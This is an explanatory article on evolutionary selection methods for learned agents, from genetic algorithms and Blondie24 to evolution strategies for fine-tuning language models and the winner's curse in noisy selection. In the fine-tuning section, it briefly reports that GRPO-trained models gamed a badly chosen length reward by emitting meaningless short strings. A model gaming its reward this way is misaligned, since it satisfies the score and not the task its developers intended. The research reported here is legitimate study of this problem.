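# Evolutionary selection among learned agents by copying winners and discarding losers

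## What it means to select among learned agents

Selection among learned agents is a family of machine-learning methods that improve a group of programs by scoring them on a task, copying those that score well and discarding those that score badly. The copies usually differ slightly from the originals, and the cycle repeats for anywhere from a few rounds to thousands. Engineers have used these methods to find the weights of small neural networks, to guide the training of larger ones and, more recently, to improve agents built on language models.

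In a simple example, five agents, A to E, play a game with no luck in it and score 7, 4, 9, 2 and 5 points. A supervising program deletes D, which scored lowest, replaces it with a copy of C, which scored highest, and alters the copy slightly at random. Then all five play again, and the program repeats the procedure.

The average score in the first round is 5.4. If the alteration does not affect the copy's play, the average rises to 6.8 in the second round only because the group's membership has changed, not because any agent has become better at the game. A score above 9 can appear only when an alteration helps, and from then on the program will copy the agent that carries it.

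An *agent* is any system that chooses actions, and its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation, or with what probability. The policy is often a neural network, which computes its output by simple arithmetic using many adjustable numbers called *weights*. Copying such an agent means copying its weights, while copying an agent built on a language model may mean copying its prompts, tools and code instead. The agents are "learned" in that nobody wrote their policies by hand. The *population* is the set of agents that the program scores and compares, and *fitness*, or score, is the number by which it ranks them. In biology, an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves relative to the average, whereas in these methods a programmer decides beforehand what fitness measures, and the number of copies follows from it.

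### The three conditions

The logic of the loop comes from biology. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (unequal copying), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change. In the five-agent game, the random alteration adds variation to whatever differences the agents started with. Deleting the lowest scorer and copying the highest makes the copying unequal, and C's copy inherits its weights.

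We can switch off the conditions one at a time, starting with alteration. Without it, the program replaces D, then B, then E, then A, and after four rounds the population is five identical copies of C. The average is then 9 and no longer changes.

Without inheritance, a fresh agent with random weights would take each empty place. The group would still improve for a while, because the program keeps throwing out bad newcomers, but none of them would inherit C's skill, and a newcomer in round 1,000 would be no more likely to play well than one in round 1. If the program instead ignored the scores and chose at random which agents to delete and which to copy, the descendants of one agent might still take over all five places by luck, but selection would not favour better play.

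Lewontin's version is very general. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so copying a file of weights from one disk to another qualifies, as do genes and culture. He also denied that individuals must compete for something scarce. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use undergo selection if one divides faster. Selection schemes for agents often keep the population at a fixed size, so that every new copy replaces another agent, but they do this to stay within a computing budget, and the definition doesn't require it.

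Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the wording is too strict in one respect, because offspring have to inherit the trait but not the fitness that went with it. If tall parents have more children than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has stopped bringing anyone extra children by then. A copied agent inherits its parent's weights and therefore its behaviour, but its score also depends on the task, which may have changed by the time the copy plays. If the task is a game against the other agents, it will have changed, because the opponents have.

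Godfrey-Smith requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations, so a heavily altered copy still counts. He also doesn't require variation to be random. An engineer or another program can alter a copy to improve it, and selection can still operate on the results, though it then explains less of the improvement.

### From bit strings to a checkers player

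Computer scientists took up the idea a few years before Lewontin's paper. Holland (2010), in *Genetic Algorithms*, recalls that the first attempts to combine evolution with computing, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, fared poorly, which he blames on their reliance on random mutation without mating. By the mid-1960s he had developed the genetic algorithm. It starts with random strings of 1s and 0s, each encoding a candidate solution, and rates them. High-rated strings then mate in pairs by swapping everything to one side of a randomly chosen point, which is known as crossover. The offspring replace low-rated strings, and about one symbol in 10,000 flips at random. In Holland's theory, most of the improvement comes from crossover, because it brings good partial solutions together. How far his principles govern adaptive systems remains controversial, according to *Adaptive Computation*, an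 essay on his legacy in *Communications of the ACM*. The strings could also encode agents. Robert Axelrod and Stephanie Forrest evolved players for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each player was a string of 64 bits, one giving its next move for each possible history of the last three rounds.

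Researchers next applied selection to neural networks. In *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program without Using Human Expertise*, Chellapilla and Fogel describe how they bred Blondie24, a checkers program that looks a few moves ahead and uses a neural network to judge the positions it could reach. They began with 15 networks with random weights. In every generation, each network produced one offspring, a copy with a random amount added to each of its 5,046 weights, which made 30 players. Each player then played five games against opponents drawn at random from the population, scoring 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw, and −2 for a loss. The 15 players with the highest totals became the next parents.

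After 840 generations and six months of computing, Chellapilla and Fogel relayed the best network's moves in 165 games against people on an Internet gaming site. It earned an expert rating of about 2,046, higher than 99.61 percent of the site's rated players. It was still far weaker than Chinook, the best checkers program of the time, whose makers had chosen its features from human expertise and tuned them by hand.

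Selection produced only part of that result. The look-ahead was a standard search routine, and the network received the difference in piece count directly as an input. To find out what the evolved weights added, Chellapilla and Fogel matched the network against a program that judges positions by piece count alone. With equal look-ahead, the network won 10 of the 11 games that had a winner. With equal computing time, which lets the simpler program search deeper, it won 8 of 10, a margin that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.11). So the evolved weights added something beyond piece count, but each test had only fourteen games, including draws, which is too few to estimate reliably how much they helped.

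The Blondie24 experiment also did without crossover, the mating that Holland considered critical, since every offspring had a single parent. His doubts were about rare flips in strings of bits, which differ considerably from shifting every weight in every copy. Still, Blondie24 makes it hard to argue that selection among agents needs crossover.

### How selection differs from gradient descent

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent instead, which keeps one network and alters it along a computed direction. The procedure measures the network's error on some examples. For every weight it calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and how steeply. Then it moves all the weights a little way downhill:

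$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $L$ the error, $\nabla L$ the list of slopes and $\eta$ the size of the step. Selection does not calculate these slopes. A typical scheme first changes the weights at random, $w' = w + \sigma z$, where $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The changed agent then plays, and the program keeps or discards the whole agent.

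Selection uses experience inefficiently. In each generation, 150 games of checkers determined only which 15 of 30 networks would stay. There are about 155 million ways to make that choice, so one generation of play could provide at most about 27 bits of information for adjusting the 5,046 weights in each network. A gradient, by contrast, provides a separate number for every weight at every step.

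Early comparisons of the two methods disagreed. In *Training Feedforward Neural Networks Using Genetic Algorithms*, Montana and Davis (1989) reported that a genetic algorithm classified sonar images better than backpropagation, the standard way to compute the slopes, though they kept building more knowledge of the problem into their algorithm. In the more systematic experiments of *Empirical Studies on the Speed of Convergence of Neural Network Training*, genetic search at best matched the faster variants of backpropagation, and only in very small networks.

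Selection can use almost any score. Gradient descent needs an error that changes smoothly with the weights, or at least a usable estimate of its slope. Chellapilla and Fogel note that selection only requires being able to tell which of two solutions is better. The score can be whether an agent won a game or whether a program passed its tests. The agent can also contain text and code, which cannot be slightly increased the way a weight can.

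Holland saw a different advantage in the population, which is that it samples many regions of the possible solutions at once. He pictured these solutions as a landscape in which height stands for quality. A single climber who always goes uphill may end up on top of a minor hill. Holland was comparing populations with simple hill climbing, but gradient descent also works from one position at a time.

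The older approach has not died out either. Miikkulainen (2025), in *neuroevolution book*, announced an MIT Press textbook on neuroevolution, or evolving neural networks, that also covers methods for optimising deep learning and generative models. Evolution also combines well with gradient descent, since agents can learn by gradient descent between rounds of copying.

### Borderline cases

Some common techniques look like selection among agents but meet only part of the definition. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes, say, 16 answers to the same question, a scorer rates them, and the user receives the best one. The answers vary and 15 are discarded, but the same model with the same weights answers the next question, so the first contest doesn't improve the next 16 answers. This is selection without inheritance, as is training ten networks from different random starting weights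 and releasing the best. If engineers train a language model on its own winning answers, the next batch inherits something from the winners, and the case for calling it evolution gets stronger, although there is still only one agent at a time.

*Successive halving* discards the losers without copying the winners. An engineer starts 16 training runs with different settings, stops the worse half after a short time, trains the rest for longer, and repeats this until one run is left. Godfrey-Smith calls the same pattern in biology culling. Individuals of a type that fights off disease badly die faster than the rest, so the proportions in the population change, but nobody reproduces. He mostly rejects the view that this counts as evolution by natural selection, because culling is only part of that process. The winner of successive halving is always one of the original 16 runs, improved by its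 own training, and its settings never become the starting point for better ones. If the engineer filled the empty places with altered copies of the survivors, all three conditions would hold.

Reinforcement learning in a single agent is harder to distinguish from selection, because it also works by trial and reward. The agent tries actions and adjusts its weights so that those that led to reward become more probable. Chellapilla and Fogel see the difference in how each method gives credit. Reinforcement learning tries to assign credit or blame for a game's final result to the individual moves. Their evolved networks received only a point total after at least five games, with no indication of which games or moves had earned the points.

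One could object to this distinction because, if Lewontin's principles apply to anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, they should also apply to the actions inside one agent, whose probabilities rise and fall much like the numbers of competing strains. The analogy seems fair, but in it the actions multiply, while the agent that performs them is neither copied nor discarded. Reinforcement learning can weaken one bad move and leave the rest of the policy mostly unchanged, whereas selection among agents keeps or discards the whole policy. A network that wins at checkers therefore passes its bad habits to the next generation along with its good ones.

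Selection acts only on the score, so two agents with 9 points each are equally eligible to be copied, however else they differ. Chellapilla and Fogel could not identify which features of the game their best network relied on, and its human opponents often called its moves strange. Neither fact could have affected its survival during the 840 generations of selection, which depended on its total points from checkers games.

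## Copying the best networks and mutating them

The program in the five-agent game copied one winner and deleted one loser per round. With a thousand agents, the programmer has to choose how many high scorers become parents and how many times to copy each one. These choices determine how fast the average score rises and how soon the agents become alike. Most programs use one of three rules.

*Truncation selection* copies only agents in a fixed top fraction of the ranking. For example, the program might keep the top 20 percent by score as parents and fill each place in the next population with a copy of a parent picked at random. An agent just below the cut leaves no copies, and the best agent leaves no more, on average, than any other parent. The checkers experiment used a mild form of truncation selection, keeping the best 15 of 30 networks.

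In *tournament selection*, the program fills each place by drawing a few agents at random and copying the one with the highest score, so it doesn't have to sort the whole population. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) explains that the size of the tournament controls the strength of selection. In a large tournament, a mediocre agent will nearly always meet a better one. Tournaments of two are common, according to *Tournament versus Fitness Uniform Selection*.

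*Fitness-proportional selection*, or roulette-wheel selection, gives each agent a chance of winning a place equal to its share of the total score. In the five-agent game the scores add up to 27, so C, with 9 points, wins each place with probability 1/3, and D, with 2 points, with probability 2/27. The rule is sensitive to how the programmer writes the score. If every agent received a bonus of 100 points, C's chance would fall to 21 percent and D's would rise to 19 percent, even though C would still be 7 points ahead. The rule also can't handle negative totals, which the checkers networks could get. Truncation and tournaments use only the order of the scores, so the bonus wouldn't affect them.

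*Elitism* can be added to any of these rules. The program copies the highest-scoring agent unchanged into the next population, so that a harmful mutation or an unlucky draw can't eliminate it. If luck affects the scores, the highest scorer may not be the best agent.

### How hard a rule selects

*Selection intensity*, a measure from population genetics, puts these rules on one scale. It is the distance between the mean score of the chosen parents and the mean score of the population, in standard deviations:

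$I = \dfrac{\bar F_{\text{parents}} - \bar F}{s}$

Here $\bar F$ is the population's mean score and $s$ its standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around the mean.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the intensity of truncation selection depends only on the fraction $p$ of networks that the program keeps. It equals $\varphi(z)/p$, where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off $z$. For the top 20 percent, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean and the curve's height there is 0.28, so the parents average 0.28/0.2 = 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Filling the next population entirely with their copies therefore raises the mean by the same amount, before any mutation.

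A less drastic scheme, *winner duplication*, replaces only the lowest scorers with copies of the highest and leaves the middle of the ranking alone. Suppose the bottom 20 percent are replaced with copies of the top 20 percent. On a bell curve, the top group averages 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom group 1.40 below, so each replacement gains 2.80 on average. Because a fifth of the population is replaced, the population's mean rises by 0.2 × 2.80 = 0.56 standard deviations.

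Tournaments of two are about equally strong. *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*, a comparison of crossover and mutation, gives their intensity as $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is also about 0.56. The intensity is 1.16 for tournaments of five and 1.54 for tournaments of ten.

Under fitness-proportional selection, the mean rises by the variance of the scores (the square of $s$) divided by their mean. In the five-agent game, this rise is 5.84/5.4, or 1.08 points, but with the 100-point bonus it would be 0.06. Selection also weakens during a successful run as the mean rises and the scores bunch together, even when large improvements are still possible.

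The figures for the bell curve hold only for the first round, because selection changes the distribution. Replacing the bottom fifth once reduces the standard deviation to 0.83 of its original value. Without mutation, a second round raises the mean by 0.46 of the original standard deviation, compared with 0.56 in the first, and the mean can never exceed the best agent's score, as in the five-agent game. In a population of 100, that score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the original mean.

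### Takeover and the loss of diversity

We can work out how quickly a population reaches this ceiling under tournaments of two. Suppose there is no mutation, scores contain no luck, and the best agent and its copies make up a share $x$ of the population. A place goes to some other agent only if both draws miss the best one, which has probability $(1-x)^2$. So in every round the share of all the other agents gets squared. The best agent starts with a share of $1/N$ in a population of $N$, and if each round goes as expected, its share after $k$ rounds is

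$x_k = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{2^k}$

In a population of 100 agents, the best agent's copies make up 2 percent after one round, 27 percent after five, 72 percent after seven and over 99 percent after nine. Their share nearly doubles every round until they begin to meet each other in tournaments. A population of 1,000 takes only slightly longer, passing 99 percent after 13 rounds. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014), which used a genetic algorithm to search string theory models, notes that this takeover time grows with $\log N$ under tournament selection but typically with $N \log N$ under roulette-wheel selection.

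The best agent can be lost by chance while there is only one copy of it. In the first round, 100 tournaments draw 200 contestants, and the chance that none of them is the best agent is $0.99^{200}$, or 13 percent. Over the first few rounds, about one run in five loses the best agent for good. Elitism removes this risk and takes up only one place in the population.

When one agent takes over the population, all the others are lost. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) describes a simple way to approximate this loss of diversity by counting the agents that a round does not select. Truncation at 20 percent discards 80 percent of the population each round, while tournaments of two discard about 43 percent in a large population. Some of this loss is due to chance, because about 37 percent of the agents would leave no copies even if the program picked every parent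 at random.

Some discarded agents may have been good at part of the task, such as the endgame in checkers, and without crossover that skill is lost with them.

The gain from a round of selection is the selection intensity times the standard deviation of the agents' scores. Once all agents are copies of one, that standard deviation is zero, so even the strictest selection rule gains nothing until mutation makes the copies differ again. Most mutations have no effect or do harm, so they tend to lower the average score. They need to be large enough to make the copies play differently from their parent, but small enough not to destroy the parent's abilities.

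Mutation makes the agents differ again, but it does not bring back those that selection removed. The new variants are all close to the recent winners, so strict selection makes fast progress in a small region of the possible networks and abandons the rest early. Changing the selection rule may not help much. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* found the similarities between the common rules more striking than their differences, and most of these rules use only an agent's score.

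### Evolving networks to play Atari games

In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber AI Labs tested how well truncation, mutation and elitism could work without gradients. They used Atari video games from the 1970s and 1980s, a standard test for reinforcement learning. The network received only the screen's pixels and chose the joystick moves. It had more than four million weights, about 800 times as many as the checkers network. Many researchers had assumed that a simple genetic algorithm would fail at that size.

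The algorithm started with about 1,000 networks with random weights. Each played one episode of the game, and its fitness was the final score. The top 20 became parents. To make each of the next 1,000 networks, the program picked one of the 20 at random and added noise of size $\sigma$ = 0.002 to every weight. It did not use crossover. The program also copied the best network unchanged into the next generation. Because Atari scores vary from one episode to the next, it chose this network by running the ten top scorers for 30 more episodes each and taking the one with the highest average. Keeping 20 parents out of 1,000 is severe selection, with an intensity of about 2.4 if scores were normally distributed.

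Storing and sending around 1,000 networks of this size would take a lot of memory and time, so Such and colleagues stored a list of numbers called seeds for each network instead of its weights. A computer generates random numbers with a fixed calculation that starts from a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A network's weights therefore depend only on the seed of its first ancestor and the seed of each mutation since. After 500 generations, this list of 28-bit seeds takes up less than 2,000 bytes, while four million weights take up about 16 million. Any machine can rebuild the network by repeating the mutations in order. This only works for networks that evolved in this way, because the list records the network's lineage.

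Such and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm's scores on 13 games with published scores for three other methods. DQN learns to predict how many points each action will lead to, A3C adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and evolution strategies is a relative of the genetic algorithm. They also ran a random search, which generated about as many networks as the genetic algorithm had tried and kept the best one. The table has the scores for five of the games.

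| Game | Genetic algorithm | Random search | DQN | A3C | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 4,536 | 1,164 | 797 | 191 | 370 |
| Venture | 969 | 488 | 163 | 23 | 760 |
| Kangaroo | 3,790 | 1,099 | 7,259 | 94 | 11,200 |
| Seaquest | 798 | 503 | 5,861 | 2,355 | 1,390 |
| Asterix | 1,850 | 1,197 | 4,359 | 22,140 | 1,440 |

Over all 13 games, the genetic algorithm had the best score of the four learning methods on three. In one-on-one comparisons, it beat each of the other methods on six. It took about four hours on one powerful desktop computer, compared with 7 to 10 days for DQN, but it played a billion frames of each game, five times as many as DQN. The comparisons are loose because the methods played different amounts and A3C's scores came from games with different starting positions. Such and colleagues call the comparisons preliminary and claim only that each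 method does well on different games.

The random search, which involved no copying, beat DQN on three games and A3C on six. In Skiing and Venture, the best of the first 1,000 random networks already scored higher than DQN did after its full training. Good networks are apparently common among random ones in these games, so a high score is weak evidence that selection helped. Comparing the genetic algorithm with the random search is a fairer way to measure the effect of selection. The genetic algorithm scored higher on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine.

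The genetic algorithm did much worse on a different kind of task, teaching a simulated humanoid robot to walk. Such and colleagues ran it with populations of 12,500, and it needed about 1,500 generations to reach the score at which researchers consider the problem solved, compared with about 100 for evolution strategies.

### Evolution strategies copy no winner

The name "evolution strategies" goes back to the 1970s and covers several algorithms. The version that competed with the genetic algorithm comes from *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and most of the later work on language models builds on it. It also mutates a network many times and scores every mutant, but what it does with the scores is different. It keeps one central network with weights $\theta$ and updates it like this:

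$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \dfrac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i$

Here $n$ is the number of mutants, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $F_i$ is the score of mutant $i$, whose weights are $\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is a list of standard normal random numbers. The program averages the mutations, weighting each by its mutant's score. It then moves the central network in the direction of that average and discards all the mutants.

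Suppose a network has a single weight of 2, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. One mutant has a weight of 2.1 and scores 5, and the other has a weight of 1.9 and scores 3. The weighted sum is 5 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 2, and dividing it by $n\sigma$ = 0.2 gives 10. With $\alpha$ = 0.005, the weight moves to 2.05. The genetic algorithm would have copied the mutant with 2.1. Evolution strategies instead produce a weight that neither mutant had, and the losing mutant's score affects the result as much as the winner's.

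The number 10 in this example is also the slope of the score between the two mutants. With many random mutants, the weighted average estimates the slope for all the network's weights at once, which is why Such and colleagues classify evolution strategies as a gradient-based method. Strictly, it estimates the slope of a smoothed score, which is the average score over the whole cloud of mutants around the central network. This average changes gradually even if the score jumps, so the method works when ordinary gradient descent has no slope to follow.

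Because evolution strategies improve the average of the cloud, they can ignore a single excellent mutant. Such and colleagues saw what looks like an example in a maze where a robot had to pass through a narrow corridor. The robot got stuck near the corridor in eight of ten runs. Their explanation is that a few mutants made it through while others crashed into the walls, so the average was no better than before. A genetic algorithm would copy the few that made it. But a network in the middle of a cloud of good mutants still works after small changes to its weights, while a single lucky winner may not.

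Evolution strategies only partly resemble selection among agents. The mutants vary, and each contributes to the next round according to its score, which is similar to unequal copying. But no mutant survives, and there is only ever one lineage. No agent can take over the population, because the program generates new mutants with the same spread in every round.

### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this method to large language models with up to 8 billion weights, using 30 mutants per round. Earlier experiments had used well over a thousand mutants per round for networks with a few million weights or fewer. Until 2025, few researchers expected the method to work on large language models, because a random change to a billion weights seems unlikely to improve the model. Qiu and colleagues rescaled the scores in each round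 to average zero, so the model moves away from mutations that scored below average.

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. They compared evolution strategies with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With the same number of scored answers for every method, evolution strategies reached the highest accuracy on all seven models. Evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with 21.4 for the better of two GRPO settings and 17.9 for PPO.

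Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with the same evolution strategies code but a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of eight combinations of model and task. Both studies tested two of the same models on Countdown. For the Llama model with 1 billion weights, evolution strategies reached 16.8 percent in the first study and 15.2 in the second, while GRPO rose from 14.5 to 37.6. For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion, evolution strategies rose from 37.3 to 53.0 and GRPO from 14.8 to 56.4. Evolution strategies scored about the same or higher in the second study, so much of their lead in the first seems to have come from a weak implementation of GRPO.

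Accuracy on one attempt may also be the wrong place to look for a difference. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, gave both methods about the same amount of computing and measured how often a model solved a problem on a single attempt and how often at least one of 32 attempts was right. GRPO gained more on single attempts. Evolution strategies did better over 32. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the average over six tests was:

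| | One attempt | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO tends to concentrate on the kinds of answers that already succeed, so the model loses some rarer ways of solving a problem. Evolution strategies kept more of them, at least in these experiments. The effects are small, though, and on the largest model, with 7 billion weights, evolution strategies lowered the average single-attempt score from 60.1 to 59.6 percent.

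Qiu and colleagues also reported that evolution strategies were less prone to exploit a badly chosen score. They rewarded a model only for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. Under GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies had no such penalty and never did this in four runs at each of two settings. Qiu and colleagues think that such a trick works only for very particular weights, so most mutants around them would score badly and lower the average. This explanation fits how the method works, but the experiment was small and did not test it separately.

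Other researchers have tried to make the method cheaper. Every mutant of a large model needs its own random number for every weight, and the processors then spend most of their time moving these numbers around. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced EGGROLL, which builds each mutation of a weight matrix from two much thinner matrices:

$E = \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{r}}AB^{\top}$

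If the weight matrix has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $n \times r$. The rank $r$ can be as low as 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 mutation takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. All mutants share the original weights, and each adds only a small correction to the result. The average of many such mutations can still change the matrix in any direction. Training reached up to 91 percent of the speed of running the model on the same hardware without training, about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies with large populations.

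Sarkar and colleagues used this method to train a small language model from scratch, with 1,048,576 mutants per round. The model predicted text slightly better than a comparable one trained by gradient descent, but training it took about 180 times as much processor time. The method is more practical for fine-tuning. On Countdown, EGGROLL brought a model with 1.5 billion weights to 35 percent accuracy, while GRPO reached 23 percent with the same hardware and time. That model was an RWKV, a design that needs little memory per answer, which makes large populations easy to run. The two methods performed about equally on Qwen models, which have the more common transformer design.

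Mutations of such low rank are an unrepresentative sample of all possible changes, and this can bias the updates. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) constructed a score for which EGGROLL moves away from the best solution even when it starts right next to it. The example requires large mutations and a score that changes sharply within their range. If the score is a quadratic function of the weights, the average update is exactly right at any rank. Otherwise, the first error term shrinks in proportion to $\sigma^2/r$. The extra random error from using rank 1 is only 0.098 percent for a matrix of width 4,096.

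Kaya and Hashemi found a larger saving in testing each mutation once instead of twice. The released EGGROLL code adds each mutation to the weights for one test and subtracts it for another. Their variant, LOO-ROLL, runs one test and compares the score with the other mutants' average score, which leaves time for more mutations or more rounds. Given the same time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 experiments on models with up to 14 billion weights, and significantly worse in none. Ba and colleagues had also found no benefit from testing mutations in both directions when the model has to write out its reasoning. This may be because the two versions' answers soon diverge, so comparing them directly cancels little of the noise.

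The most serious objection to evolution strategies is that they can damage abilities the score doesn't measure. While Abdi and colleagues trained the Qwen model on Countdown, they kept testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday description. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 rounds, but accuracy on HellaSwag kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Evolution strategies also moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their original values as GRPO did. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) likewise found that the two methods reach similar accuracy through very different changes to the weights.

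Ba and colleagues confirmed the drift, though in their runs it was only 41 to 44 times as large as under GRPO. Averaging some 30 random mutations always leaves some noise. In weights that hardly affect the score, nothing corrects this noise, so it adds up over the rounds as a random walk. Ba and colleagues could undo most of the changes, smallest first, before accuracy on the task fell noticeably. They doubt that the drift causes the forgetting, and suspect that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its small training set of 200 examples. Their own models mostly kept their abilities on tests unrelated to the training.

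Both results can be right, since the studies used different training sets and different tests of what the model had kept. Abdi and colleagues looked for forgetting in only one model on one unrelated test, so their result shows only that forgetting can happen. Ba and colleagues covered more models and tests, but they too warn that evolution strategies may preserve some abilities and not others, especially if a model learns new tasks one after another.

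## Telling a better agent from a luckier one

In the five-agent game, C scored 9 points because it was the best player. Most real tests also involve luck. An agent may draw easy tasks or weak opponents, and one built on a language model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. An agent's *measured score* is its *true ability* (the average it would score over infinitely many such tests) plus an error that averages zero. The program that copies and discards agents has access only to the measured score.

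Suppose one agent can solve 50 percent of the tasks of some kind and another can solve 55 percent. Each takes its own test of $n$ randomly drawn tasks. The better agent leads by 5 percentage points on average, but the standard deviation of its lead is

$\sqrt{\dfrac{0.50\times 0.50+0.55\times 0.45}{n}}\approx\dfrac{0.705}{\sqrt{n}}$

With 10 tasks each, this is 22 points, so the worse agent often comes out ahead.

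| Tasks per agent | Chance that the better agent ranks first |
|---|---|
| 10 | 59% |
| 60 | 71% |
| 200 | 84% |
| 540 | 95% |

These figures are based on a normal approximation and ignore ties, which would occur about one time in six with 10 tasks. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the agents. If they were only 1 point apart, each would need about 13,500 tasks for the better one to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher.

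Giving both agents the same tasks prevents either from getting an easier set by chance. Only the tasks that one agent solves and the other fails then affect the comparison. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. The difference between two versions had a variance of about 0.03 to 0.2 per task, compared with 0.50 in the example above. At those values, 30 to 220 shared tasks would be enough to detect a 5-point gap 95 percent of the time. Two unrelated agents would differ on more tasks, so using the same tasks for both would reduce the number needed by less.

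### How luck weakens selection

The same reasoning applies to a whole population. Let $s_T$ be the standard deviation of the agents' true abilities and $s_e$ that of the errors. If the two are independent, the measured scores have variance $s^2 = s_T^2 + s_e^2$, and a share $s_T^2/s^2$ of it comes from real differences. The chosen parents lead the population by $I \times s$ in measured score, where $I$ is the selection intensity. If ability and error are both normally distributed, the same share of that lead is real, so the expected true gain is

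$R = I s\cdot\dfrac{s_T^2}{s^2} = I\,\dfrac{s_T^2}{s}$

This is a form of the breeder's equation, which animal and plant breeders use to predict how much the next generation will improve.

Suppose a population's true abilities average 50 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the program copies the top 20 percent, a selection intensity of 1.40. With perfect measurement, the average would rise by 7.0 points. The gain falls to 5.0 points if each agent is tested on 100 tasks, and to 2.1 points with 10 tasks. The program discards 80 percent of the agents in every case, but the 10-task test produces less than a third of the improvement possible with perfect measurement.

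Unlike truncation selection, fitness-proportional selection isn't weakened by noisy scores. *Optimal resampling for the noisy OneMax problem* (2016) credits Miller and Goldberg with the proof. The rule's intensity is $s$ divided by the mean score, so $s$ cancels and the expected gain is $s_T^2$ divided by the mean. But the rule is weak even without noise, and in the population above it would gain only 0.5 points per round, less than truncation selection gains with 10 tasks.

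### Why the winner's score is too high

If 100 agents can each solve exactly half of all tasks and each takes a 10-task test, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one of them solves 9 or more. That agent would still average 5 on new tests. Selecting the highest score therefore favors lucky agents as well as better ones, even when the test is sound.

When agents do differ in ability, the parents' scores overstate their ability by $I s_e^2/s$, the part of their lead that is due to luck. In the population tested on 10 tasks, the parents score 23 points above average but are only 2 points better, so their scores are 21 points too high. Statisticians call this overstatement the winner's curse.

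Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores in loops where a model repeatedly revised a short instruction for classifying text or solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. Every round used the same 16, 64 or 256 tasks. Hu and Tang then tested the final instruction on 600 other tasks. With 16 selection tasks, the instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher in the loop than on the other tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

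In separate runs, they scored every version on the large test to compare the winner's measured lead over the other new versions with its real lead. With 16 tasks, between 1 and 51 percent of the measured lead was real. The formula predicted these shares with an average error of 6 percentage points.

An inflated score can also hold back progress in later rounds. If the program keeps a lucky winner's score, or retests the winner on the same tasks, a better agent may fail to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in and found patterns consistent with it, though their experiments could not isolate its effect.

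Retesting the parents in every round to correct for lucky scores can backfire. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) showed that simple algorithms tolerate much more noise if they never retest a parent. A retest can make a good parent look bad, and then a worse offspring easily replaces it. An undeserved high score did less harm in that setting, because a solution that deserved the score was only a few changes away. Such scores may do more harm with language-model agents, because improvements can be harder to find. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 percent of new versions in Hu and Tang's closely measured runs were better than the current one.

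### Choosing among 100 skills

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, tested whether selection can find the better candidates from very few results. They had a language model write 100 *skills*, which are texts of advice that an agent reads before it starts work. With each skill, the agent attempted 11 tasks at least eight times each. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult jobs done on a computer's command line. The selection rules were based on only the first attempt or two, and the researchers estimated how good each skill was from the remaining attempts.

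Choosing by the result of one attempt picked the better of two skills 49.7 percent of the time (±1.9 points), no better than chance. Using two attempts, the parent-selection rules from GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, two established methods for improving an agent's instructions, picked the better skill 48.6 percent of the time (±2.6 points). Language models that judged the full record of an attempt were right 45 to 49 percent of the time.

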